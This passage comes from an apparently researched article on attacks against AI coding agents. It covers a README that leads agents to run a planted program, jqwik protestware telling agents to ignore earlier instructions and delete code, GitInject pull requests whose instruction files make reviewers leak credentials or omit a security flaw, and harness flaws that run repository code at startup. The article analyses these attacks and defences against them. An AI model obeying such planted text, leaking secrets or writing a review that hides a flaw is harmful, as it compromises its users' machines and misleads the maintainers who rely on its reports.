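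The code in geopy also never called the planted program, so a developer who installed this copy and used it without any review would not have set the program off. Milanov and Khlaaf point out that some teams might have agents automatically vet each new version of a library to catch this kind of tampering. In such a system, the check would start the attack with nobody watching.

The AI Now Institute attributes the failure to models' inability to tell untrusted data from instructions, and concludes that no improvement to the model can fix it. That explanation fits Ye and colleagues' experiments on role confusion better than it fits this case. The README recommended a tool to contributors rather than ordering the agent to do anything. An agent that knew where the recommendation came from could still have followed it, as a hurried human might, so the failure seems to be at least partly poor judgement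 about whom to believe.

The distinction matters because developers could plausibly train a model not to run a library's own programs while assessing whether the library is safe. The model would then have to refuse to run the library's tests, which are programs too. Milanov and Khlaaf expect that attackers could always find another variation, but their experiment does not show that better training would fail. They did not look inside the models, so the results can't distinguish confusion about the source of the text from misplaced trust in it.

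Sonnet 5 sometimes noticed that the added files were not part of the published geopy, and Opus 4.8 sometimes noticed that the program was not what the surrounding files implied. Both still ran the program. A human security reviewer who found an unexplained program in a library would probably report it as the main result of the review. The models noticed the discrepancy but did not conclude that the program might be malicious, so they had no reason to stop. This resembles Wen and colleagues' finding that a model can carry a clear internal sign of an attack and still comply, although here the models noticed something odd rather than an attack.

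The researchers also asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether they saw any prompt injection attempts in the library. Neither did. Milanov and Khlaaf caution that the answer depends on the model, the context and the phrasing, and a friendly recommendation of a tool is easy to miss when looking for hidden commands. Still, if a user asks an agent to check for planted instructions before starting work, a "no" is weak evidence that there are none.

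### What the demonstration did not measure

The AI Now Institute reports no success rate. Milanov and Khlaaf write that they repeated the attack "numerous times, with success", but don't say how many attempts they made or how many failed. They also say that a model noticed a discrepancy in "some" runs, without giving a number. Day and colleagues' experiment shows that researchers can measure such rates, and Willison relays a claimed 80% success rate for a later attack on auto mode by the security researcher Johann Rehberger.

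Even a low success rate would be serious, because an attacker who tampers with a popular library can try the attack on every user who has it reviewed. The missing success rate would be more useful to a developer choosing between models or permission modes. The attack was written for Sonnet 4.6 and worked unchanged on the other three models, which is good evidence that the weakness is not limited to one model or company. The published runs don't show whether the newer models resisted it more often. Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI suggested in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* that a more capable agent may be better at carrying out whatever instruction reaches it. The runs are consistent with that, but they would also be consistent with the newer models falling for the attack half as often.

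The write-up includes only one request to the agent, and the word "testing" in it encourages the agent to run code. A user who asked the agent to read the code and report its concerns might have seen a different result.

The attack also stops once the planted program has started. Milanov and Khlaaf did not try to gain higher privileges, spread to other machines or break out of a sandbox. The Hacker News describes the program as running directly on the host, outside any sandbox. Codex, however, normally runs shell commands inside a sandbox. Auto-review decides, among other things, whether to allow requests to go beyond that sandbox, so a misled classifier might have let the program run outside it. The write-up does not explain what happened to the sandbox in the Codex runs, though that affects how much damage the same attack could do to an ordinary Codex user.

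Nobody had reported a real attack of this kind when the demonstration appeared. The researchers' online version replaces the malicious program with a harmless one.

### A maintainer's protest

An attacker could get files into a library by taking over a maintainer's account or the system that publishes releases. A maintainer could also plant them. Milanov and Khlaaf cite a recent case in which a maintainer addressed a destructive message to coding agents.

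*Protestware for coding agents* (Nesbitt, 2026) describes a case involving jqwik, a tool for testing Java programs. Version 1.10.0, released on 25 May 2026, printed a line during every test run with instructions to ignore earlier instructions and delete the jqwik tests and code. jqwik erased the line from interactive terminals, but it stayed in captured output, which is what an agent receives. A user noticed it two days after the release, following an automatic update. The maintainer, who considers generative AI unethical, called it "openly communicated resistance". By 28 May the release notes strongly discouraged using jqwik with coding agents and the user guide explained the message, but the line remained.

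According to the security company Snyk, Claude Code flagged the message on the first test run, refused to act on it and traced it to the file it came from. The AI Now Institute adds that other agents did not stop it, but doesn't name them. The difference between the two instructions can explain why Claude Code succeeded here and failed in Friendly Fire. An order to delete code in the middle of test results looks like an attack because it is blunt and unrelated to the user's task, while the suggestion in Friendly Fire to run a security checker looked like help with the job.

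The maintainer's code was already running on the user's machine when it printed the message, so it could have deleted the files itself. Earlier protests did similar damage directly. Nesbitt recalls that in 2022 the package node-ipc overwrote files on computers with Russian and Belarusian addresses. The jqwik release only printed text, which could do harm only if an agent treated it as a command. This let the maintainer target only people who used agents. It also left little for security scanners to find, since they look for things like network calls and unexpected changes to files. Checks on where the release came from would have passed too, because the rightful maintainer had published it normally.

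### A repository without the harmful part

Reading a project's files carefully may not reveal what it will do when it runs. Hall and Engelbrecht (2026), researchers at 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for finding security flaws in generative AI, demonstrated this two weeks before Friendly Fire. In *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, they prepared a repository whose set-up process fetched the harmful part from the internet.

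The developer asked Claude Code to get the newly downloaded project working. The agent followed the set-up notes, met an ordinary-looking error and applied the fix given in the error message. The fix ran the set-up process, which fetched the attacker's commands and gave the attacker interactive control of the machine under the developer's user account. The attacker could then get any passwords and access keys available to the developer, and could change the commands at any time without touching the repository. Hall and Engelbrecht name no model, version or permission mode and give no success rate, so their account is little more than evidence that the attack can work.

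They say that the repository contained no malicious code and that no human reviewer would ever see the harmful part. The second claim is true of the commands that eventually ran. But the files showed that the set-up process would execute whatever an outside server returned, and a careful reviewer of an unfamiliar project should object to that regardless of the response. Claude Code had been asked to fix a problem and seems to have treated the recommended command as a routine repair.

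Hall and Engelbrecht want agents to show the user what a set-up command will run, including the scripts it calls and anything those scripts download. This would give the user a better basis for a decision than the command's name. But it would also be a lot to read, and the user may be using an agent to avoid that reading.

### Should agents review untrusted code?

The AI Now Institute recommends against letting any AI agent take in untrusted data if at least one of these conditions holds:

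- The agent can execute arbitrary code.
- It has access to a security-critical environment, which includes the machine it runs on, configuration files and remote services.
- Its output goes into an automated process that doesn't clean its input, or informs decisions about security or safety.

The advice is for organisations with safety-critical operations, and Milanov and Khlaaf argue for it by ruling out the alternatives. They don't expect better models to solve the problem, for the reason already given. They don't trust approval classifiers because malicious code can take endless forms and a classifier that matches patterns will miss some. Sandboxes also have flaws, and the researchers cite two vulnerabilities in Claude Code's sandbox that became public in 2026. An agent that can't run commands is less useful.

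The remaining option is for a human to approve each action, which removes most of the reason for using an agent. People also tend to defer to automated systems and pay less attention as requests increase, and a developer without security training might not recognise the warning signs. In its summary for policymakers, the AI Now Institute goes further and calls agentic AI unfit for safety-critical and national security uses. It was responding to a push for adoption, including a US executive order of June 2026 that promoted AI for cyber defence.

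Milanov and Khlaaf told Anthropic and OpenAI about the attack, although it fell outside the scope of the companies' programmes for reporting security flaws. Neither company had answered ITPro's request for comment by the time it published *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity could be turned against*.

Mahammadli, speaking to Infosecurity Magazine, accepts that agents can't reliably separate text from instructions and that a model update won't fix this. He rejects the conclusion that AI is unsuitable for defensive work. He blames the practice of giving a single process untrusted data, the power to run commands and access to sensitive systems, with only a classifier for protection, when developers could separate those powers.

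A user can begin the review with an agent that can only list, open and search files. After reading the geopy README, the agent might still conclude that the checker was harmless, but it could not run the checker. If the review then requires running the library's tests, the user can run them on a disposable machine with no credentials or network connection. The 0DIN attack would fail there because the machine could not download the harmful part, and a program like the one in Friendly Fire would have very little to steal.

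Vaughan (2026), in *The Friendly Fire Exploit*, makes a similar argument about Codex. He recommends that anyone reviewing a stranger's code keep network access off, approve each command personally, and add a fixed rule to the harness that blocks scripts from the repository under review. A fixed rule does not depend on the model's judgement, so a persuasive README can't override it. Vaughan concedes that an approval classifier may make the same mistake as the agent, that a tired developer may approve the script, and that any single layer of protection can fail.

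Both sides therefore agree that a sandbox escape is possible. Milanov and Khlaaf treat this as a reason not to rely on isolation, but they did not demonstrate an escape, and their recommendation would rule out much more than the set-up they attacked. If the review runs on a disposable machine, an attacker would need a second flaw to get out of it, and most people who tamper with libraries presumably won't have one. This is much less reassuring for a power station or a military network, where the attacker may be a government.

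The recommendation's last condition excludes even a read-only agent if its report informs a security decision, as nearly every security review does. This condition is harder to answer because McCauley and colleagues' results suggest that planted text could lead such an agent to declare a dangerous library safe. But it may be more sensible to keep the agent and use its report differently. A suspicious file that the agent points out is worth checking even if an attacker wrote the README, while "no problems found" should count for little.

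Leaving the code unreviewed is also risky. Konrad (2026) reported that Anthropic said its model Claude Mythos Preview had identified thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities across every major operating system and web browser. People had been reviewing much of that software for years. Braz and colleagues' experiment also showed how much human reviewers miss, so an organisation that gives up agents can't assume its staff will find what the agents would have found.

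That benefit comes largely from a different kind of review, however. The makers of operating systems and browsers mostly want to find honest mistakes in code they control, where outsiders have fewer chances to plant a misleading README. Friendly Fire concerns code from strangers, who may be malicious. A company could follow the AI Now Institute's advice for unfamiliar libraries, at least by keeping agents that run commands away from them, and still use agents freely to look for flaws in its own software. The two cases overlap, though, because most companies' software includes many libraries that somebody else wrote.

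## Pull requests that bring their own instruction files

The programmer in Friendly Fire started the agent herself and chose the folder it would read. Many projects instead run a coding agent on a server whenever someone submits a pull request, so an outsider's contribution both starts the agent and supplies much of what it reads. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) showed that the contribution can also supply the instruction file, which the harness then loads as the project's own guidance for reviewing that contribution.

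### How an automated reviewer runs

An automated reviewer usually runs in a CI workflow, a job that a server carries out when something happens in a repository. On GitHub, the project's owners write a workflow file that sets which events start the job, what steps it takes and what permissions it has. A review then goes roughly like this:

1. Someone opens a pull request, often from a fork, which is their own copy of the repository.
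2. GitHub starts a temporary machine called a runner.
3. A checkout step copies code onto the runner. By default this is the merge commit, meaning the project as it would look if the maintainers accepted the change.
4. The harness starts in that folder, loads any instruction files it finds and gives the model its task, often with the pull request's description included.
5. The agent reads the change, perhaps runs some commands, and posts its review.

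*Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) describes a simpler design, in which a program sends a model the changes one file at a time and posts the answers as comments. Agents have since taken over much of this work. In September 2026, Isbarov and colleagues found about 30,300 workflow files on GitHub that referred to Anthropic's Claude Code Action, 2,200 that referred to OpenAI's equivalent and 1,600 that referred to Google's. Some of the projects containing these files presumably let only trusted people start the agent.

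The job can hold two kinds of credential that an attacker would want. One is a repository token, which lets the job post comments and, with enough permission, change the project. The other is the key to the AI provider's service, which the owner pays for.

The event that starts a job determines its access to secrets and its token's permissions. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* describes the two main choices. Under the ordinary event, `pull_request`, GitHub assumes that a contributor working from a fork may control everything in the job, including the workflow file, so it provides a read-only token and withholds other secrets. Under `pull_request_target`, GitHub takes the workflow file and, by default, the code from the project's main branch. Because none of that comes from the contributor, the job gets the project's secrets and a token that can write. The protection fails if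 the project's owner sets up this privileged job to fetch and run the contributor's code.

Neither event suits an AI reviewer very well, because the reviewer needs access to both the provider key, which is a secret, and the contribution. Owners who want an agent to review every outside contribution therefore have a reason to choose the privileged event and fetch the contributor's files anyway.

### An outsider's file at the owner's level of trust

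These rules are meant to stop a stranger's code from running with the project's privileges. They suited older CI jobs, which followed fixed scripts. An agent can also misuse its privileges because of something it reads, and an instruction file is the most authoritative text in the repository.

If a contributor adds or edits an instruction file, the checkout step puts that version on the runner, and the harness loads it before the model sees any of the proposed change. Isbarov and colleagues found this behaviour in the command-line tools of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The agent therefore completes its review under instructions that the maintainers have not yet accepted and might reject on sight.

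Training a model to distrust pull-request descriptions does not fix this, because the harness presents the instruction file as the owner's guidance.

Researchers had earlier attacked instruction files in code editors. *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, 2025) described the Rules File Backdoor, which used invisible characters to hide instructions in the rules files that Copilot and Cursor read. SC Media reported that both assistants, when asked to produce a web page, added an external script as the hidden text instructed and did not mention it in their replies. Cursor's makers responded that this was not a vulnerability in their platform. That May, GitHub (2025) began showing a warning on files that contain hidden text.

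*Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured how often such attacks work. Its test system, AIShellJack, used 314 planted instructions, covering 70 techniques from a standard catalogue of attacker behaviour, in rules files from a popular public collection. Cursor and GitHub Copilot carried out the attacker's commands in 41% to 84% of cases, depending on the set-up. The researchers had switched on automatic approval of commands, so these rates apply to users who don't review commands before they run.

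In both cases, a developer had chosen to use the file and was sitting at the machine. In a CI workflow, the file arrives with the pull request under review, and often nobody is watching the agent.

### Eleven attacks on live workflows

The test system that Isbarov and colleagues built is also called GitInject. For each test, it created a new GitHub repository, installed a workflow, submitted the attack as an outsider would, let GitHub run the job, recorded the outcome and deleted the repository. The researchers owned every repository and paid for every model call. They used the vendors' published workflows unchanged, except that they switched Google's from the ordinary event to the privileged one.

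They tried eleven attacks on five workflows from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, an open-source coding agent. Five were meant to steal a credential, four to make the reviewer overlook a flaw, one to reveal the names of the owner's private repositories, and one to run up the owner's bill. Six of the eleven used an instruction file. The others used a pull request's description or the text of an issue, which is a bug report or request that anyone can file.

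The researchers ran each attack five times on each model they tested it against. For most attacks, a program checked the repository for the intended effect, such as a stolen token in a public comment. An attack that makes a reviewer miss a flaw leaves no such trace, so a model judged those reviews and the researchers read every verdict.

Of the 23 combinations of attack and workflow, 15 succeeded with at least one model. Every provider's workflow was vulnerable to at least one attack that the researchers rated high severity. The billing attack worked on all four providers, although a hostile pull request cost the owner only about $1.11 with Claude Opus 4.7. The table shows how many of the other attacks worked on each model.

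| Model | Through a description or issue | Through an instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

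The two columns cover somewhat different attacks, so better evidence comes from pairs with the same model, workflow and text, where only the text's location changed. Two instruction-file attacks succeeded against each of seven models, which gives fourteen pairs. In ten pairs, the text worked from the instruction file but failed from the pull request description. In the other four, it worked from both.

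Three of the ten pairs, one for each Gemini model, concerned the key to Google's AI service. On all three models, a request for the key failed in all five runs when it was in the description and succeeded in all five when it was in the instruction file. Since the wording was identical, the models must have been responding to where the harness put the request, as they are trained to do under the instruction hierarchy, rather than recognising it as malicious.

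Changing the wording made no difference either. For each location, Claude Opus 4.8 paraphrased two attacks ten times each, and the researchers tested the paraphrases on Claude Sonnet 4.5. All twenty in the instruction file succeeded, and all twenty in the description failed.

Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both instruction-file attacks, although older models from the same companies had complied. A model can decline an instruction even when the harness presents it as trusted. Isbarov and colleagues don't treat the newer models' resistance as a trend, because they tested only two attacks per model and the most capable Gemini model they tested complied with both. The experiment also can't show whether the resistance came from general ability, training against such attacks or the system prompt. It didn't measure whether the two models still follow an owner's real guidance, which can look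 much like an attacker's.

The researchers repeated two of the Claude attacks on GitLab and Hugging Face, two other sites that host code, using workflows they wrote themselves. The instruction-file versions worked every time on both sites. The description versions always failed on GitLab, but on Hugging Face the credential theft succeeded in five of five runs and the manipulated review in one of five. Isbarov and colleagues suspect that the Hugging Face agent treats a description as equal in authority to the owner's guidance, but they did not examine the agent to check.

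It is less clear how many of these attacks an outsider could carry out on GitHub. The Claude and Codex review workflows ran under the ordinary event, which gives a fork no secrets. A reviewer run from a fork would normally lack the provider key it needs to call its model, and any repository token it leaked would be read-only. Isbarov and colleagues cited this restriction as their reason for switching the Gemini workflow to the privileged event, but they left the other two unchanged. The Claude and Codex results therefore apply most directly to attacks by contributors who can already create a branch in the project, and to projects whose owners have given the reviewer its key some other way.

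### A review that leaves out the flaw

Credential theft is the more obvious danger, but attacks on the reviewer's judgement may be harder to prevent. In these tests, the pull request added a module to protect a website's users from forged requests. The module took slightly longer to check a guess at a secret token when more of the guess was correct, so an attacker could in principle work out the token from the response times.

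The same pull request added an instruction file that narrowed the review to exclude this kind of flaw. Claude followed the restriction. It reported some minor issues unrelated to security and stated that the module handled token comparison appropriately. When the researchers submitted the module without the instruction file, Claude reported the flaw, so the file caused the omission.

Nothing in that review would look wrong to a maintainer. The agent ran no unusual commands, took no secrets and contacted no outside servers. The instruction was also plausible, because large projects divide responsibility for security among teams. To see the problem, a model would have to know that the contributor had written the instruction, and the harness had removed that information.

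Taking away the agent's access to private data or the network would break up the lethal trifecta, but the agent could still write a misleading review.

How much harm this does depends on what happens after the review. In *SEVRA-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for misled review agents, the agent's approval merges the change immediately. By default, GitHub's own reviewer, Copilot code review, leaves comments that don't count towards a project's required approvals, though owners can allow it to approve. Duma and colleagues found that AI reviewers are often the only reviewers, so even a comment can matter a good deal.

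### Defences and what they cost

Isbarov and colleagues tested several defences that change the workflow but not the model. They used the nine attacks that arrive through pull requests, and five ordinary review tasks to measure how much each defence reduced usefulness.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that still worked | Which ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 5 | 9 of 9 | All |
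| Checkout step does not keep the repository token | 5 of 5 | 6 of 9 | Four manipulated reviews, theft of the Gemini key, billing |
| Fewer tools for the agent | 4 of 5 | 5 of 9 | Four manipulated reviews, billing |
| Markdown files removed from the checkout | 4 of 5 | 3 of 9 | Both attacks through the description, billing |
| Agent runs only for trusted authors | 4 of 5 | 0 of 9 | None |
| Agent may advise but not merge | 4 of 5 | 9 of 9 | All, though the agent can no longer merge the change itself |
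| First three defences together | 4 of 5 | 2 of 9 | One manipulated review, billing |
| First three plus trusted authors only | 3 of 5 | 0 of 9 | None |

The first defence is one line in the workflow file (`persist-credentials: false`). It had no downside in these tests, so the researchers recommend it for every project, whether or not it uses an AI reviewer. It protects only the repository token, not the provider key, which is a separate credential.

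Restricting the agent's tools stopped all the credential thefts, because the agent could no longer run the commands they needed, but it stopped none of the manipulated reviews. Those attacks succeed when the reviewer leaves out a sentence it would otherwise have written. Tool restrictions can't prevent this, because the attack only requires the reviewer to read the change and post a comment, which it must be able to do to review code at all.

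Removing Markdown files works better against manipulated reviews because the outsider's instruction file never reaches the harness. However, the reviewer can then no longer check documentation changes. The files to remove also vary by vendor, and Isbarov and colleagues saw the list grow during their study, so a complete list may be out of date after the next release.

The filter on authors has a perfect score mainly because every attack in the test came from outside the trusted group. It blocks reviews of strangers' contributions, which may be the ones a busy maintainer most wants help with. It also doesn't protect against a harmful instruction file that the project has already merged. GitHub (2026) now lets owners set a similar rule for all their workflows by choosing which people and events may start one.

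The score of nine out of nine for advice-only permissions seems too harsh. The researchers counted a manipulated review as a successful attack whether or not anyone acted on it, and this defence leaves the decision to merge with a person. But that person would base the decision on a misleading review, so the defence helps only if they would have looked at the code anyway.

A maintainer could also approve each run before it starts. Isbarov and colleagues left this out of the comparison because the review would no longer be fully automatic and because an approved run is as exposed as any other. Approval might still help in practice, because a maintainer can quickly see whether a pull request touches an instruction file, and that takes much less expertise than finding the flaw in the code.

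All the usefulness scores come from five tasks, so one failed task lowers the score by a fifth. The scores are more reliable as evidence that a defence reduces usefulness than as a measure of how much.

### Loading the guidance from the main branch

Another remedy is to have the agent review the contributor's code but load its instruction files from the branch the maintainers control. The agent still gets the project's own guidance, and an outsider can't alter that guidance without first getting a change accepted.

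Anthropic had begun to do this by the spring of 2026. In *fix*, a proposed change to the Claude Code Action, the GitHub user mahangu (2026) explains that the action already replaced a pull request's main instruction file with the trusted version before starting the agent, and proposes doing the same for more of the files that Claude Code loads. The action has treated some settings files the same way since version 1.0.74, according to the OSV vulnerability record *CVE-2026-47751*. The Claude results in *GitInject* may therefore not hold for later versions. Isbarov and colleagues reported their findings to GitHub, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google before publishing, and warn that any of the results may have changed since.

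GitHub has meanwhile restricted the privileged event, `pull_request_target`. In June, GitHub (2026) released a version of its checkout step that blocks the most common ways of fetching a fork's code under that event. GitHub also blocks the event itself in public repositories unless the owner explicitly allows it (*pull_request_target blocked by default December 2*, 2026). The Gemini tests relied on this event, so a public project would now have to opt in to the same exposure. Private repositories keep the old behaviour. GitHub also holds some suspicious runs until an owner approves them (TechRepublic, *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them*).

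GitHub moved in the opposite direction from Anthropic in July, when it announced that Copilot code review would read instruction files from the branch under review instead of the branch it would merge into (GitHub, 2026). This lets a team try out new instructions before merging them, which isn't possible when the reviewer reads instructions only from the main branch. But it also lets whoever submits a change write the instructions for its review. The same update put Copilot's reviews behind a firewall by default, which should make theft harder but doesn't stop someone from manipulating the review.

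Isbarov and colleagues did not test Copilot, so there is no measurement of how easily instructions in a pull request would mislead it. The feature would be safer if it used new instructions only from people who already have permission to change the project, who are also the people most likely to need it.

### Simulated tests and five runs

Most earlier tests of agent security used simulators, which imitate the results of an agent's tool calls without running anything. Isbarov and colleagues compared three well-known simulators (AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu) with their own live results. The comparison covered 69 combinations of attack, model and task. In live runs, the attack succeeded in 14 of these and failed in 55.

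| Simulator | Real attacks it missed | Failed attacks it counted as successes | Agreement with live runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 10 of 14 (71%) | 8 of 55 (15%) | 74% |
| InjecAgent | 14 of 14 (100%) | 0 of 55 | 80% |
| ToolEmu | 14 of 14 (100%) | 0 of 55 | 80% |

The misses happened because a simulated runner has no real credentials. When a misled model requested a secret, the simulator returned nothing and the test recorded the attack as failed. AgentDojo's false alarms happened because it did not reproduce the sandbox and network limits that stop some attacks on a real runner.

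The agreement column is misleading. InjecAgent and ToolEmu predicted that all 69 attacks would fail, and 55 did. They therefore scored higher on agreement than AgentDojo without identifying any of the 14 attacks that worked.

The percentages of missed attacks also need careful interpretation, because six of the ten kinds of task the researchers chose depended on features of a live runner that the simulators lack. A different selection would have produced fewer misses. Isbarov and colleagues accept that nobody designed these simulators for CI workflows, and that adding the missing features would narrow the gap. The comparison is good evidence that a clean result from a simulator gives little assurance about a CI workflow, but it doesn't measure how simulators perform in general.

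Live runs can also reveal that a proposed attack would fail in practice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggested an attack in which planted text in a test's output would lead a repair agent to attach a release label to unreviewed code. It worked in all five runs from the repository owner's account. When the researchers tried it from a fork, as an outsider would have to, GitHub never started the job, so they dropped the attack from their results.

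Five runs are few, however. When an attack succeeds in none of $n$ runs, the method the researchers used puts the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate at

$$\frac{z^2}{n + z^2}, \qquad z \approx 1.96$$

If an attack fails in all five test runs, the 95% Wilson interval for its true success rate extends up to 43.4%. If it succeeds in all five, the interval extends down to 56.6%. An attack with a 20% success rate would fail all five runs about a third of the time ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$).

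The researchers tested more than fifty combinations of attack, workflow and model on GitHub, running each five times. In every combination, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. If three of the combinations had a true success rate of 20%, there would be about a 96% chance of a mixed result in at least one of them, assuming that the runs were independent. Middling success rates must therefore have been rare in this set.

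That reasoning can't show which of the zeros are safe. This matters because an outsider can easily submit another pull request. An attack with a 20% chance of success has about an 89% chance of working at least once in ten attempts, although the maintainers would have received ten strange pull requests by then.

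## Repositories that run code before the model reads anything

The attacks described so far needed a model to act on a stranger's text, so their success depended partly on the model. On 1 September 2026, Manifold Security disclosed attacks that work regardless of the model. A repository's settings named a program, and the harness caused it to run while collecting basic facts about the project. This happened before the model had read anything from the repository and, in some tools, before the user had answered the trust prompt.

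### Version-control queries at startup

When a harness starts in a folder, it usually uses git to find out which branch is open and which files have changed. Git reads some of its settings from a hidden folder inside the repository. One of these settings, meant to speed up large projects, specifies a program for git to run when it looks for changed files, so an attacker who prepares the repository can choose that program.

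The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) lists eight such flaws in seven command-line agents. Claude Code and Hermes Agent ran the program before the user accepted the trust prompt. Qwen Code ran it before the user had logged in, and Grok Build ran it at the first keystroke. In goose, it ran when the user started a code review, before goose contacted the model.

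The model had not made a tool call, so there was no proposed action for a user or an approval classifier to review. Codex's sandbox didn't help either, because the harness itself had called git. According to OpenAI's record of the flaw, reproduced in CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-19592*, the program ran outside the sandbox with the user's privileges and could read, change or delete the user's files.

Most programmers download a repository by cloning it, and an ordinary clone does not copy these settings, which makes the attack much harder to deliver. The victim had to receive the whole folder, for instance in an archive, on a shared drive or on a USB stick. A programmer who cloned a library to have it reviewed would have been safe from this attack, but someone who unpacked a job applicant's exercise might not have been.

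Half the flaws were still open when Manifold retested the agents on the day of publication:

| Agent | Status on 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| goose | Fixed in 1.44.0 |
| Codex (command line) | Fixed in 0.131.0 |
| Cursor | Fixed |
| Claude Code, at startup | Fixed by 2.1.196 |
| Claude Code, second route | Open in 2.1.252 |
| Hermes Agent | Open in 0.21.0 |
| Qwen Code | Open in 0.22.3 |
| Grok Build | Open in 1.0.13 |

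OpenAI published three records of its own that day, crediting three unrelated research groups. The first covers both the command-line tool and the Codex desktop application. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19592* lists the desktop application as fixed in version 26.519.22136 for macOS and 26.519.21041 for Windows. Another record, reproduced in Enginsight's *CVE-2026-19593*, describes a similar result in the desktop application through different git settings. Opening the folder was enough to trigger it, with no trust prompt, command approval or contact with a model. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex Improper Neutralization of Control Sequences Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also fixed a flaw in how Codex passed arguments to git, which could run an attacker's code when the user opened a malicious folder.

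### An old flaw that came back

Manifold said that the vulnerability was "not in the model, or in anything new". Visual Studio Code and the JetBrains editors had the same weakness until their makers fixed it around the end of 2021. In Claude Code 2.0.34, released in November 2025, Anthropic stopped the startup query from running before the trust prompt. The security company Sonar reported in April 2026 that a related problem remained. Manifold then found the original behaviour again in version 2.1.193, released on 25 June.

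A harness may call git from many places, so a developer who adds a feature can easily reintroduce the problem. Delaying the startup query until the user has answered the trust prompt protects only that query. Switching off the dangerous setting in every call to git is more thorough, but other settings can have the same effect, as in the second Codex record.

Other researchers had also been finding these flaws. According to paddo (2026) in *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit*, five of Manifold's eight reports were duplicates. If several groups found the flaws independently, attackers could plausibly have found them too, although Manifold's disclosure is not evidence that anyone had used them.

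Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification* describes a flaw that Manifold reported on 20 July. A cloned repository could run commands before the trust prompt and outside the sandbox, even when the user had switched the sandbox on. Within three days, Cursor stopped commands from running before the prompt, but it closed the report as having no security impact and published no advisory, so users who relied on advisories would not have known to update.

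The security company Mindgard made the other finding and reported it to Cursor in December 2025. When Cursor opened a project and looked for git, it could instead find and run a program supplied by the project. Cursor had not patched the flaw when The Hacker News (2026) covered it seven months later.

Fixes for these flaws do not stop attacks that persuade the model. Friendly Fire, for example, worked on versions of Claude Code that already had the fix for the startup query.

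### After the trust prompt, before the first request

A project can also start programs after the user trusts its folder but before the user asks for anything. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) describes tests of this stage in Codex and Claude Code. The best-known way to start a program at this stage is a hook, a command that the harness runs at a set point in a session. Codex requires a second decision from the user for most hooks. Since version 0.129.0, it has recorded a fingerprint of each hook's definition and skipped the hook until the user reviews that definition. The user has to review the definition again if it changes, but the fingerprint doesn't cover the contents of any script that the hook starts.

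The Datadog researchers found that, in both tools, a project could get the same result without a hook. In Codex, they used an MCP server, which gives an agent extra tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. A local MCP server is a program on the user's machine, and Codex started the one named in the project's settings as soon as the user trusted the folder. In Claude Code, the project's settings could change which program ran when the harness called git. Neither method needed a reply from the model or approval of a shell command.

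Cloning a repository copies these settings because they are in ordinary project files. The attacker therefore doesn't need to send an archive or a USB stick, but the user must still accept the trust prompt. Datadog Security Labs cites a campaign described by Microsoft in which fake recruiters persuaded developers to clone and trust malicious projects, and Visual Studio Code then ran a task from the project. It also cites three malicious packages that installed Claude Code hooks, which ran whenever a developer reopened an affected project.

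A developer could inspect the project before trusting it, and the researchers publish a search for common startup settings. They warn that an empty result does not show that a project is safe, because any program can give its own meaning to a setting, and an attacker needs only one hiding place that the reviewer misses. They advise developers to treat trusting a project "like running its setup script", and to open unfamiliar projects only in a disposable environment.

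### The dispute over the trust prompt

Vendors and researchers disagree about whether a repository that runs code is exploiting a vulnerability once the user has clicked "yes". When PromptArmor, a security company, reported that a trusted project could run code as Codex started, the reply was that the user was "already accepting the risk" and that Codex was working as intended. Asking the user was at least an improvement, since Codex versions up to 0.23.0 loaded a project's settings and ran the commands in them without asking, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-61260* (2026).

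For Adversa AI's May 2026 report *TrustFall*, Rony Utevsky prepared a project that defined an MCP server and approved it in advance in its settings. When the user accepted Claude Code's trust prompt, the server started outside any sandbox with the user's full privileges. It could read saved credentials and source code from other projects before the model had done anything. Gemini CLI and the command-line tools for Cursor and Copilot also started project-defined servers once the user accepted a trust prompt.

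Anthropic declined the report as outside its threat model. According to Adversa AI, the company treats the trust prompt as the security boundary for all of a project's configuration, so a user who accepts the prompt consents to everything in that configuration. Code that runs after the user accepts is therefore expected behavior. Anthropic does treat code that runs before the prompt as a violation of the boundary, and it had patched such a case in October 2025.

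Adversa AI accepts that Anthropic may draw the boundary there, but objects that users aren't told what their consent covers. Before version 2.1, the prompt included a warning that a project's MCP settings could run code, and users could trust the folder with MCP servers switched off. In the newer prompt, users are asked whether they created or trust the project, and told that Claude Code will be able to read, edit and execute files "here". That wording understates the access they are granting, because an MCP server can reach files anywhere the user can.

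The prompts in the other tools show that vendors could disclose more:

| Tool | Mentions MCP servers | Lists them | Default answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No | Trust |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes | Trust |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No | Trust |
| Copilot CLI | No | No | Trust |

Listing the servers offers limited protection, because the project's author chooses their names and can make a malicious one sound like a routine tool. The user can still see from the list that something is about to run, which might be enough warning for someone who only wanted to read the code.

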